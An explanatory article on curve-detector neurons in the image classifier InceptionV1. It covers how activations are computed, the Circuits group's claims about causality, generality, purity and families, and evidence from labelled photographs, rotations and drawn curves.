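# Matching Neuron Activations to Human Concepts: Curve Detectors in Image Networks

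## What a neuron's activation is, and what it means to call a neuron a curve detector

A curve detector is a neuron in an image-recognition network whose output rises when a curved line or edge near a particular orientation appears in a particular part of the picture. The best-studied examples are ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers at Google and two American universities published in 2014. These neurons came to detect curves as the network learned to name the objects in photographs, without anyone designing them to do so. A group at OpenAI later identified them and studied them for months as part of Circuits, a project that tried to explain a network through its individual neurons and the connections between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) places Circuits among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI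 research that studies how networks work internally.

Labeling the ten neurons is a small example of a general problem. A network contains only numbers, and a researcher who labels one of them "curve" is making a claim that could be false in several ways. Knowing where the number comes from helps clarify what the claim means.

### From pixels to activations

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. Each layer turns the grid it receives into a new one, until the last layer produces one score for each kind of object. In a convolutional network, most layers repeat one small calculation at many places in the grid.

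In a three-by-three patch of a grey picture, each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). We multiply each pixel by a weight, which is −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. We then add up the nine results and add a fixed number, the bias, here −0.5. If the left column is dark (0.1 each) and the right column is bright (0.9 each), the total is 2.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.9. Swapping the two sides gives −2.9, and an evenly grey patch gives −0.5. The last step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the results for the three patches are 1.9, 0 and 0. With these weights, the calculation is a crude detector of vertical edges that are bright on the right.

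The total before the ReLU step is the pre-activation, and the number after it is the activation. The ReLU discards some information. The reversed edge and the blank patch both end at zero, although the reversed edge was far below the threshold and the blank patch was close to it. Researchers therefore look at the pre-activation to see how close a neuron came to firing.

Written out for a neuron c at position (x, y), the calculation is

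z_c(x, y) = b_c + Σ w_c(i, j, k) · a_k(x + i, y + j)

a_c(x, y) = max(0, z_c(x, y))

Here z is the pre-activation, a the activation, b the bias and w the weights. The sum runs over every place (i, j) in the small patch and every neuron k of the previous layer; in the first layer, the three colour values replace those neurons. The weights and the bias are the same at every position (x, y). Repeating the calculation at every position in the picture gives a grid of activations called a channel.

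*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article on computing images that excite parts of a network, uses "neuron" only for a channel at one position, whereas the literature on curve detectors uses it for the whole channel. In the latter sense, a curve neuron is a single set of weights, and its activation in a photograph may be high near the top left corner, where the rim of a plate appears, and zero everywhere else.

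A neuron in the second layer adds up first-layer activations, each of which already depends on several pixels. The patch of the picture that can affect a neuron at one position, its receptive field, therefore grows from layer to layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width r of this patch for a chain of layers:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

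Here k_l is the width of the patch that layer l takes in, and s_l is its stride, the distance the patch moves between positions. A layer with stride 2 halves the width of the grid and doubles the reach of every layer after it. The formula gives all the pixels that can affect the activation, but most of the effect may come from a smaller part of them.

### InceptionV1 up to the layer mixed3b

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a network built for the 2014 round of a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The contest supplied about 1.2 million training images, each with one of 1,000 labels. Seven copies of the network, with their predictions averaged, won the contest. The right label was missing from their five best combined guesses for 6.67% of the test images. Some labels distinguish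 similar things, such as Siberian huskies and Eskimo dogs, but none is "curve". During training, the designers attached two small extra classifiers to the middle of the network, which had to predict the same labels. So if a neuron in the finished network responds to curves, that response is a by-product of learning to name objects.

The curve neurons are in the fifth layer from the input by the Circuits group's count, which leaves out the layers that only shrink the grid. The layer sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the third column is calculated from them using the receptive-field formula.

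| Layer | Grid of positions | Receptive field, pixels across | Neurons | Typical stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 7 | 64 | edges at an exact place, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 11 | 64 | edges, with some tolerance for position |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 19 | 192 | lines, corners, tiny curves, textures |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | up to 59 | 256 | simpler curves, small circles, triangles |
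| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | up to 91 | 480 | curves, spirals, boundaries of objects, fur |

For each photograph, mixed3b produces 480 activations at each of 784 positions, about 376,000 numbers in all. The layer has four parallel branches that process the output of mixed3a and differ mainly in the size of the patch they take in. The branch with the largest patch, 5 × 5 positions, has 96 of the 480 neurons. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) counted 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as plain curves, and found all 30 in this branch. They estimated the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 10^20.

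Neighbouring positions in mixed3b lie eight pixels apart in a picture 224 pixels wide, and a neuron in the 5 × 5 branch can draw on a square 91 pixels wide around each position, called its receptive field. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the Circuits project, reports that the curve neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. A full circle with that radius would be about 120 pixels across, so only an arc of it fits in the receptive field.

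### Features, directions and neurons with several meanings

In ordinary English, a feature belongs to the thing being looked at, as a curve is a feature of a plate. Interpretability researchers use the word both for the curve and for the component inside the network that responds to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) traces much confusion to this double use and recommends the philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, here the neuron, and its content, here the curve. Usage varies even among people who mean the vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to single neurons, to combinations of neurons and to the nodes of a circuit (a set of such components and the weights that connect them). It attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

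Olah and colleagues define a feature as any single number the network computes from the input, and a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. Every neuron is therefore a feature, and the debate is only about whether a given neuron is a meaningful one.

Combinations of neuron activations might be meaningful, as well as the activations of single neurons. At one position, mixed3b produces 480 activations, and a researcher can multiply each by a chosen factor and add up the results. Such a weighted combination is called a direction because the 480 factors define a direction in a space with 480 axes. A single neuron is the special case in which one factor is 1 and the others are 0. Whether single neurons deserve special attention is an empirical question. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that randomly chosen directions often seemed interpretable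 too, though less often than neurons did. This is a reason to start with neurons, but studying them alone may not be enough.

Many neurons belong to families, groups within one layer that respond to variants of the same feature. The ten curve detectors are one such family, and each responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation.

Other neurons fit no single description. Neuron 55 in the later layer mixed4e, usually written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images computed to excite it contain separate, recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, which suggests that it isn't responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way is not polysemantic, because "dog head" describes everything it responds to.

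Polysemantic neurons make it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. Neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so a high activation doesn't show which one is in the picture. Connections are also harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations. They propose that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

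### Four claims and a fifth question

The Circuits group separated the statement "this neuron detects curves" into four claims, some of which could be true of a neuron while others are false.

Causality is the claim that the curve itself raises the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. For example, a photograph of a bicycle contains both wheel rims and spokes. A neuron that responded to spokes would fire on many of the same photographs as one that responded to rims, so a researcher who looked only at those photographs could easily give it the wrong name.

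Generality concerns the range of curves a neuron responds to. If a neuron fired only for thin dark arcs on a pale background, calling it a "curve detector" would overstate what it detects. The group claimed that its neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii and are largely unaffected by colour, brightness and texture. It is fairly easy to show that a curve is nearly always present when a curve neuron fires strongly. This doesn't establish that the neuron nearly always fires when a suitable curve is present, which is harder to show.

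Purity is the claim that the neuron has no unrelated second function, which is false of 4e:55. Weak responses are harder to classify. Curve neurons fire a little for straight edges and for angles, and the group treats this as a natural extension of curve detection. That seems fair, since a short stretch of a very large circle is almost straight. But it makes purity partly a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide which weak responses are extensions of curve detection and which amount to a second function.

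The family claim is that the ten neurons together respond to curves at every orientation. Later work has qualified this claim. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes their coverage as coarse, with gaps, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found directions in mixed3b that respond to curves at some of the orientations the neurons miss. These gaps don't affect the other three claims, because each of those can be true of a single neuron.

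All four claims concern the path from the picture to the neuron. They only partly address whether the rest of the network uses the curve signal to arrive at a label. Readers can easily confuse this question with the first claim, causality, because both are about causes. But the group uses "causality" to refer only to what makes the neuron fire. A neuron could pass every test of causality in this sense even if later layers gave its output almost no weight.

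Some definitions say that part of a model represents a concept only if the model uses that part. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes Freiesleben, who sets two requirements: the part must become active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and manipulating it must change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. The four claims, even if all of them are true, would establish only the first requirement.

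### Why curves became the test case

When the Circuits group began publishing in 2020, researchers disagreed about whether networks contain many meaningful features. Some took it almost for granted that they do, and had reported neurons for eyes, heads and cars. Others suspected that such neurons had been misread, or that they mattered less than the many neurons nobody could interpret. Olah and colleagues firmly held the first view. They thought the debate suffered because researchers had no settled vocabulary for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector whose activation happens to correlate with the object.

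The sceptics' best-known evidence came from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018), which tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another. Shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network, ResNet-50, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Human observers in the same study went mostly by shape. The experiment doesn't show that these networks recognise only texture, although many readers concluded that it did. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on images with altered textures. A network that favours texture when the two cues conflict could also still contain accurate shape neurons, so the finding is much more relevant to which cues the network uses than to whether shape neurons exist.

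A newer experiment weakens it even there. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the earlier pictures favored texture by spreading it over the background as well as the object. They removed one cue at a time instead. When they smoothed away texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. That figure needs some caution, because by their own measures a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place. When they destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, the network kept 28%, while people kept 76%. This second result is more relevant to curves, because the pieces were about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them broke up contours at roughly the scale on which the curve neurons of mixed3b operate. But shuffling also broke up every other local pattern, and ResNet-50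 is a different network from the one containing those neurons, so the result makes it more plausible that curves are a useful signal but doesn't demonstrate it.

Another sceptical result concerns neurons that respond mainly to one class of object, such as cats. Meta AI (2020) increased and decreased this selectivity during training and concluded that networks do not need it to perform well. A curve is not an object class, so the result does not directly apply to curve detectors, but it is a reason not to assume that a neuron is important because a person can easily say what it responds to.

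Curves had several advantages as a subject of study. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer of an image network contains edge detectors, while almost all sceptics doubted that there were detectors for ears or faces. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. It is also easy to draw, so an experimenter can vary its orientation, radius and colour one at a time, which is harder to do with a dog. Mixed3b is close enough to the input for a researcher to trace the connections back to the pixels. Yet detecting curves is not trivial, since it has long been hard to write software by hand that finds them reliably in natural photographs.

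These same advantages limit how far a positive result would generalize. The group chose ten unusually clear-cut neurons out of 480, in a layer where many others are hard to describe simply. A sceptic could accept that all ten detect curves and still doubt that other neurons detect dog heads.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. First, images computed to activate the neurons contain curves. Second, the photographs that activate them most also contain curves. Third, the neurons respond as expected to drawn curves. Fourth, when a photograph that strongly activates one neuron is rotated, that neuron stops firing as the next one starts. Fifth, one can read a method for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons. Sixth, the later neurons that use their output respond to shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals. Seventh, a version of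 the neurons with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original.

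## How curve neurons respond to photographs

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the patches that make it fire, which researchers call dataset examples. The Circuits group collected these from ImageNet for the curve neurons, with each patch the size of the neuron's receptive field. It studied only one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b), in more detail, because part of the work required slow labelling by hand.

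### From clear curves to opposing ones

Across the dataset, 3b:379 has a mean pre-activation of about −200 and fires on only 11% of patches. Strong responses are very rare because frequencies fall off roughly exponentially above zero, with each further step of a given size dividing the number of patches by the same factor. For example, if a tenth as many patches exceed 300 as exceed 100, then a tenth as many exceed 500 as exceed 300.

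The group drew patches at random from each part of this range, including the part below zero.

| Pre-activation | What the patches typically show |
|---|---|
| strongly positive | clear curves near the neuron's preferred orientation |
| weakly positive | imperfect curves: too flat, off orientation, or with some other defect |
| near zero | straight lines or no arc at all, and some curves about 45° off orientation |
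| strongly negative | curves more than 45° off orientation |

Perhaps the least expected result is in the last row, where a curve facing the wrong way suppresses the neuron more than a picture with no curve does. Only the pre-activations show this difference. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that negative pre-activations are also often interpretable in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It credits the finding to one of the curve researchers, who labelled more than 1,500 images for the study.

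### Sorting 800 images by hand

One member of the group sorted more than 800 images without seeing the activations, because a person who knows how strongly an image excited the neuron may see curves where they expect them. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation, since a simple random sample would have consisted mostly of images that did not activate the neuron.

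The labeller sorted the images into four groups. A "curve" had roughly the neuron's preferred orientation and spanned most of the image's width. An "imperfect curve" was similar but had at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc. An "opposing curve" differed from the preferred orientation by more than 45°. Images without a curve were "unrelated".

The labels fell into largely separate ranges of activation. Almost all the images that made the neuron fire strongly showed curves. The labels were much more mixed among images that made it fire weakly, and in many of these the labeller had seen neither a curve nor an imperfect curve.

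The group rechecked such images using attribution, an estimate of how much each earlier neuron contributed to the activation, and found subtle curves in many of them. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was in the picture or an illusion. The group concluded that in these cases the neuron seems to detect curves better than a person does.

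That may be right, but the recheck is weaker evidence than the blind sorting. The group searched for curves in images that they knew had excited the neuron, using an aid computed from the network's activations. A fairer test would have had a second person search just as hard for subtle curves in images that did not activate the neuron. Also, only one person labelled the images, and he knew the hypothesis and the neuron's preferred orientation, so it is unclear how closely another person's labels would have agreed with his.

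Such labels can be unreliable. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether images contained a given concept. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen clear concepts such as "lizard". An interpretability researcher labelling curves presumably does better, but even a very low error rate causes problems when a concept is rare.

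### Rare strong responses and common weak ones

Sampling equally from every band greatly overrepresents strong responses. When the group weighted the labels by how often each level of activation occurs in the dataset, the neuron looked much less like a curve detector. The strong responses became too rare to see on the plot. Most of the remaining responses were weak, and many of the images that produced weak responses had no curve label. Most images with a curve label also seemed to fall in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. Taken at face value, this would mean that 3b:379 misses most curves.

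The group attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. For example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 patches contain a clear curve and that a labeller makes a mistake on 1% of patches. The labeller will correctly mark 99 of the curves and wrongly mark 99 of the other 9,900 patches as curves, so half of the patches marked as curves will be mistakes. Nearly all of these mistakes will be patches that activate the neuron barely or not at all, since most patches do. At the crowd workers' 13% error rate, the labeller would mark 87 real curves and 1,287 false ones.

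This is also why the group published no precision-recall curve, the usual way to report how good a detector is. Precision is the share of patches above a given activation threshold that contain a curve. Recall is the share of all curves in the dataset that exceed the threshold. Calculating recall requires counting the curves among patches with low activations, where the labels are least trustworthy. Omitting the precision-recall curve was reasonable, but it leaves a considerable gap in the evidence. The claim of generality includes the idea that a suitable curve will nearly always make the neuron fire, and the labelled photographs provide no reliable measure of how often it fails to.

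Instead, the group weighted each activation by its size. If p(x) is the probability of an activation x, then its contribution to expected value is x · p(x). Added up over all values of x, these contributions give the neuron's mean activation:

E = Σ x · p(x)

If 50 patches make a neuron fire at 400 and another 1,000 make it fire at 20, each set contributes 20,000 to the total activation, even though the first set contains less than 5% of the patches that activate the neuron. Patches that leave the neuron silent contribute nothing.

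To find how much of the mean activation comes from curves, one can combine this measure with the hand-made labels. For each band b of activations, let f_b be the fraction of images labelled as curves or imperfect curves, x_b the typical activation and p_b the frequency of the band. Then

share from curves = Σ f_b · x_b · p_b / Σ x_b · p_b

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55%. The group suggested that the rest comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that cause the neuron to misfire.

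Curves could account for 55% of the expected value even if they caused only a minority of firings. If the activations above zero were exponentially distributed with mean s, a fraction e^(−t/s) of firings would exceed a level t, and those firings would contribute a fraction (1 + t/s) · e^(−t/s) of the expected value. The strongest 5% of firings would then contribute 20% of it, and the strongest 22% would contribute 55%. The 55% figure is therefore compatible with a neuron for which roughly four firings in five are weak responses to something other than a recognisable curve.

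How much weak activations matter depends on what the next layer does with them. Its neurons compute weighted sums, so an activation of 400 initially has 20 times the effect of an activation of 20, which is the main argument for weighting activations by size. There are two reasons to think that strong activations count for even more. InceptionV1 has a max-pooling step directly after mixed3b, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. A later neuron's bias can also cancel out steady weak input. The group therefore regarded contribution to expected value as a conservative measure of the importance of strong responses.

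An experiment on another network suggests that weak responses matter more. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time. For each image in a test set, they measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct labels, and then added up the sizes of the changes. On average, the 10% of images with the strongest activations accounted for 31% of a neuron's total effect, compared with the 10% expected if all images mattered equally. The top 0.2% accounted for only about 1.5%. In the stage of ResNet-50 with a grid of 28 × 28 positions, the same size as mixed3b's, the top 10% accounted for 16.5%.

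Two features of the design probably exaggerate the importance of weak responses. Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole images by the neuron's average activation over all positions, so an image with one sharp curve in a corner could rank low. They also counted helpful and harmful changes alike, so many tiny disturbances could add up to a large total. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the 45% of 3b:379's expected value that comes from images without a curve label. Those images may contain subtle curves, in which case the neuron is purer than the labels suggest. Otherwise, later layers may be receiving much input from this neuron that has nothing to do with curves.

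### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Many researchers look only at the few images that activate a neuron most. For 3b:379, many of these show clocks. Someone who saw only them could reasonably conclude that the neuron detects clocks, because its activation is a single number for the whole patch and one cannot tell from it whether the rim, the hands or the numerals caused it. Looking at more photographs helps if some show curves on other objects. But properties that nearly always occur together in the world also occur together in photographs, however many one looks at. This is why the group needed attribution as well as the images.

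Another problem is that a neuron's strongest examples depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that converts a sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each dataset would have suggested a clear and confident label for the neuron, but the three labels have nothing in common.

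To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, and added 29 sets of ten random sentences as controls. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which sets were controls. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the controls. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion.

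They proposed three causes. The datasets cover such different parts of the language that a simple classifier could tell from BERT's numbers which dataset a sentence came from. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. Random directions produced patterns in 82% of cases, about as often as neurons did. Finally, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and some reported far more patterns than others.

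Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the experiment only on text and left images to future work. For curve neurons it is mainly a warning, because the study of 3b:379 also used a single dataset. If that study were repeated on street scenes, the strongest examples might be wheels and arches instead of clocks. These different objects would still share the same shape if the neuron detects curves. A geometric description is easier to test this way than a topical one, because any large collection of photographs contains curves.

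Using several datasets and sampling a wider range of activations address related problems. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped only 38% of the time, so a sentence with one of the strongest activations in one dataset may rank in the middle of another. Gorton cited the illusion as a reason not to rely on top examples when returning to InceptionV1, and instead took random images from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation. Equal intervals matter because samples can otherwise cluster near zero, as most did when *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, a 2020 paper that also examined InceptionV1, spaced them by frequency.

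Sampling this way has shown that many neurons are harder to describe than their strongest examples suggest. Oikarinen and Weng give the example of neuron 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50, which responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for naming neurons automatically, examined the most interpretable neurons in two layers. The names fitted the top 0.1% of images by activation well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a milder case in text, a direction that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general.

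The drop also appears when people predict how neurons will respond. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) found that strongly activating photographs helped people predict a neuron's responses more than computed images did, but the test images were extreme cases too. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) showed people the nine strongest and nine weakest images for a neuron and asked which of two new images activated it more. With extreme test images, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two networks, the researchers then replaced the extreme test images with ones from around the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Neurons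 that were easy to predict in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder ones. InceptionV1 was included only in the first test, so it is unknown how well people could predict its curve neurons' responses to less extreme images.

Some weak activations may not mean anything. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) split the activations of neurons in the last layer of ResNet18 into five ranges and used a program to match each range to labelled concepts. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons received the same vague labels, such as combinations of colours, that the program gave to untrained networks. The share was 37% in the second-lowest range and zero in the top two. If 3b:379 behaves similarly, part of its weak firing is noise, as the Circuits group suggested.

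However, La Rosa and colleagues also judged by eye that about 85% of 128 neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Earlier work that considered only the highest activations had put the figure at 31%. La Rosa and colleagues caution that their judgements are subjective, and the neurons they studied are close to the output of their network, where neurons probably respond to objects more than simple shapes. The percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for curve neurons. But because looking only at the highest activations can miss unrelated concepts, the examples from the middle of 3b:379's range are better evidence of purity than the clocks at the top. Across its range, 3b:379 goes from good curves to flawed ones, rather than switching to an unrelated concept as neuron 136 does from snow to dogs.

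Curve neurons could have a rarer second function that went unnoticed. Olah and colleagues accept that their arguments do not fully rule out other stimuli that make a curve neuron fire occasionally or only weakly. If such a stimulus caused one in a thousand weak firings, a sample of 800 images spread over the whole range of activations could easily contain no example of it.

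## How curve neurons respond to drawn and rotated curves

Two drawn arcs can differ only in radius, so if a neuron's activation changes between them, the change in radius must be the cause. Two photographs that differ in the radius or orientation of a curve also differ in many other ways, and nobody has recorded these properties for the curves in ImageNet photographs. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of how newer image networks respond to striped patterns, likewise uses artificial images because they allow precise control over a few properties.

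The method comes from visual neuroscience, where Kuffler used flashing spots to study the retina and Hubel and Wiesel used moving bars to study the visual cortex. *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus* explains that experimenters have to be selective because even a screen of 10 × 10 pixels with ten shades of grey can show 10^100 different pictures.

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property that the experimenter varies. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a flat tuning curve means the neuron is invariant to the property, and a peak means it is selective for a particular value. If the label "curve detector" is right, a curve neuron's tuning curves should have a clear peak for orientation, a broad one for radius, and almost none for colour or brightness.

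### Rotating photographs

The Circuits group first took photographs that strongly excited one curve neuron, rotated them, and recorded the activations of the whole family of curve neurons. Each neuron's activation formed a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As the photograph turned, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next started. The group called the combined plot of these bumps a joint tuning curve.

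The responses to rotated photographs are good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. If one neuron responded only to the rims of plates and its neighbour only to the arches of bridges, rotating a plate could stop the first from activating but would not activate the second. The responses are much weaker evidence that the neurons detect curves, because everything in a photograph rotates together. A family of neurons responding to the numerals of a clock at ten orientations could produce the same plot.

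### Drawing curves of many orientations and radii

To test curves on their own, the group wrote a program that draws arcs of any chosen orientation and radius. They ran a grid of these drawings through the network and displayed each neuron's activations as a heatmap, where each point stands for one drawing and its colour shows how strongly the neuron responded. Orientation varies from left to right and radius from top to bottom, with the flattest curves at the top, so each row is a tuning curve for orientation at one radius. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a Circuits article that applied the same kind of grid to another neuron family, points out that varying a second property also helps to check the results for the first. For example, it would be easy to see if a neuron's preferred orientation changed with the radius.

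The best drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation in the dataset. These drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the images computed to excite each neuron. Activations don't follow a bell curve, under which a value this high would be practically impossible. Suppose a neuron is silent on 89% of patches, like 3b:379, and its activations fall off exponentially on the other 11%. About two patches in a million would then exceed this level. The 1.2 million training photographs contain roughly 940 million patches, so more than a thousand of them would excite the neuron at least as much as the best drawing. This estimate extends the exponential pattern a long way, but it suggests plain drawings have an effect similar to that of the clearest curves in photographs.

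The bright region in the heatmap is roughly a triangle, narrow for flat curves and wide for tight ones. A tight curve excites the neuron over a wider range of orientations because it contains more orientations itself. An arc of length L on a circle of radius r turns through

L / r radians

An arc 60 pixels long turns through 14° if its radius is 240 pixels and through 57° if its radius is 60 pixels. The tighter arc can rotate further and still have a part that faces the neuron's preferred direction. A straight line does not turn, and a full circle contains every curve orientation. The triangle therefore results mainly from the geometry of the drawings, and doesn't show that the neuron is less selective when curves are tight.

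Gorton repeated the experiment and obtained similar heatmaps. She first compared her copy of InceptionV1 with the original and found that a software library had introduced small differences that significantly changed the network's behaviour. She corrected these differences, which makes the repeat more convincing because she tested the same network that the Circuits group had studied.

Thin streaks, which the group called wisps, run through the triangle in the heatmap. Neighbouring points represent drawings that look almost identical, yet their activations can differ by several standard deviations. The group concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and saw the same problem in edge-detecting neurons as early as conv2d1. It had varied only two properties of the drawings, and suspected that someone able to change every pixel could disturb the neurons much more.

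Some of this fragility may come from the way convolutional networks sample an image. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) moved drawn shapes across the receptive fields of neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier. In the fourth convolutional layer, the similarity between a neuron's responses at the centre and its responses elsewhere rose and fell every eight pixels, which matched the grid spacing in an earlier layer. The positions in mixed3b are also eight pixels apart. To find out how much this matters, one could shift each drawn curve by a few pixels in several directions and average the activations. If the wisps disappeared, they would mostly be an effect of where the curve fell on the grid.

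Whatever their cause, the wisps limit how well the word "curve" describes these neurons. Someone who knows a neuron's preferred orientation can predict roughly which drawings will excite it, but not how strongly it will respond to each, because two arcs that look the same to that person can produce quite different activations.

### Colour, fill and brightness

The group also varied properties that should not matter to a curve detector, drawing curves as filled shapes and as outlines and changing their colour and brightness. These changes had little effect on the neurons' responses, as the results from photographs had suggested. This is the most direct support for the claim of generality, because colour and shape often go together in photographs, whereas a drawing's colour can be changed while everything else stays the same.

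Curve neurons' insensitivity to colour has one known exception. Olah and colleagues report that the neurons respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colours, though they may respond equally to a red disc on green and a green disc on red. A thin outline has the same colour on both sides, so it would probably excite them somewhat less than the edge of a filled shape.

InceptionV1's curve neurons respond similarly to bright and dim curves, which may be partly due to the network's design. When Pospisil and colleagues dimmed their white shapes from an intensity of 255 to 100, the responses in AlexNet hardly changed. They attributed this to the normalization layers, which divide each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of certain other neurons at the same position. InceptionV1 also has such layers, so its curve neurons need not have learned to respond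 similarly at different brightnesses.

### From angles to curves

The heatmaps confirm that the neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii and partially to straight edges, though only in a narrow band of orientations. The neurons may therefore respond to any contour with the right orientation, whether or not it bends.

To test this, the group drew angles, each made of two straight legs, and varied them much as they had varied the curves. If an angle bends 60° away from a straight line, its legs lie 30° to either side of its overall orientation. A neuron that responds to a single leg should therefore fire twice as the drawing rotates, once as each leg lines up with the neuron's preferred direction. The heatmap did contain two lines of activation, one for each leg. The neuron responded most strongly where the lines met, at the angle that most resembled its preferred curve. It also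 responded weakly to some angles in which one leg lined up but the other bent outwards instead of inwards.

The group then drew a series of shapes that gradually changed from angles into curves. The strongest activation increased with each step towards a rounder shape, and the space between the two lines in the heatmap filled in until they formed the triangle seen in the first experiment. Rounding the corner would have made little difference if only the orientation of the contour mattered, so the result is evidence against the idea that these neurons are merely edge detectors. It also fits the report by Olah and colleagues that the neurons do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

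Curve neurons don't sharply separate curves from other shapes. Their activation rises gradually as a sharp corner is rounded into a smooth arc. A person might call a slightly rounded corner an angle, but the neurons respond to it more than to a sharp one.

These partial responses could explain some of the weak firing in photographs. Images without a curve label contributed a large share of 3b:379's mean activation, which the group attributed to labelling errors and noise. But photographs of buildings, furniture and roads contain many straight edges and corners, probably far more than clean arcs, and even a small response to each could add up to a considerable total. In that case the labels might be correct, and the neuron would be less specific to curves than its name suggests.

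### Comparing curve neurons across layers

A heatmap shows one neuron in detail but is too bulky for comparing whole families, so the group introduced the radial tuning curve, which plots a neuron's activation around a circle. The direction from the centre gives the orientation of the drawn curve, and the distance gives the activation. The plot of a neuron that responds to a narrow range of orientations looks like a petal, and the plot of a complete family looks like a flower. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the same kind of plot for a newer type of network.

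InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, starting with conv2d2. Some neurons in conv2d2 prefer several small curves nested inside one another at the same orientation. Others, called combed edges, respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out at right angles and to curves. Neurons that respond to a single plain curve first appear in mixed3a.

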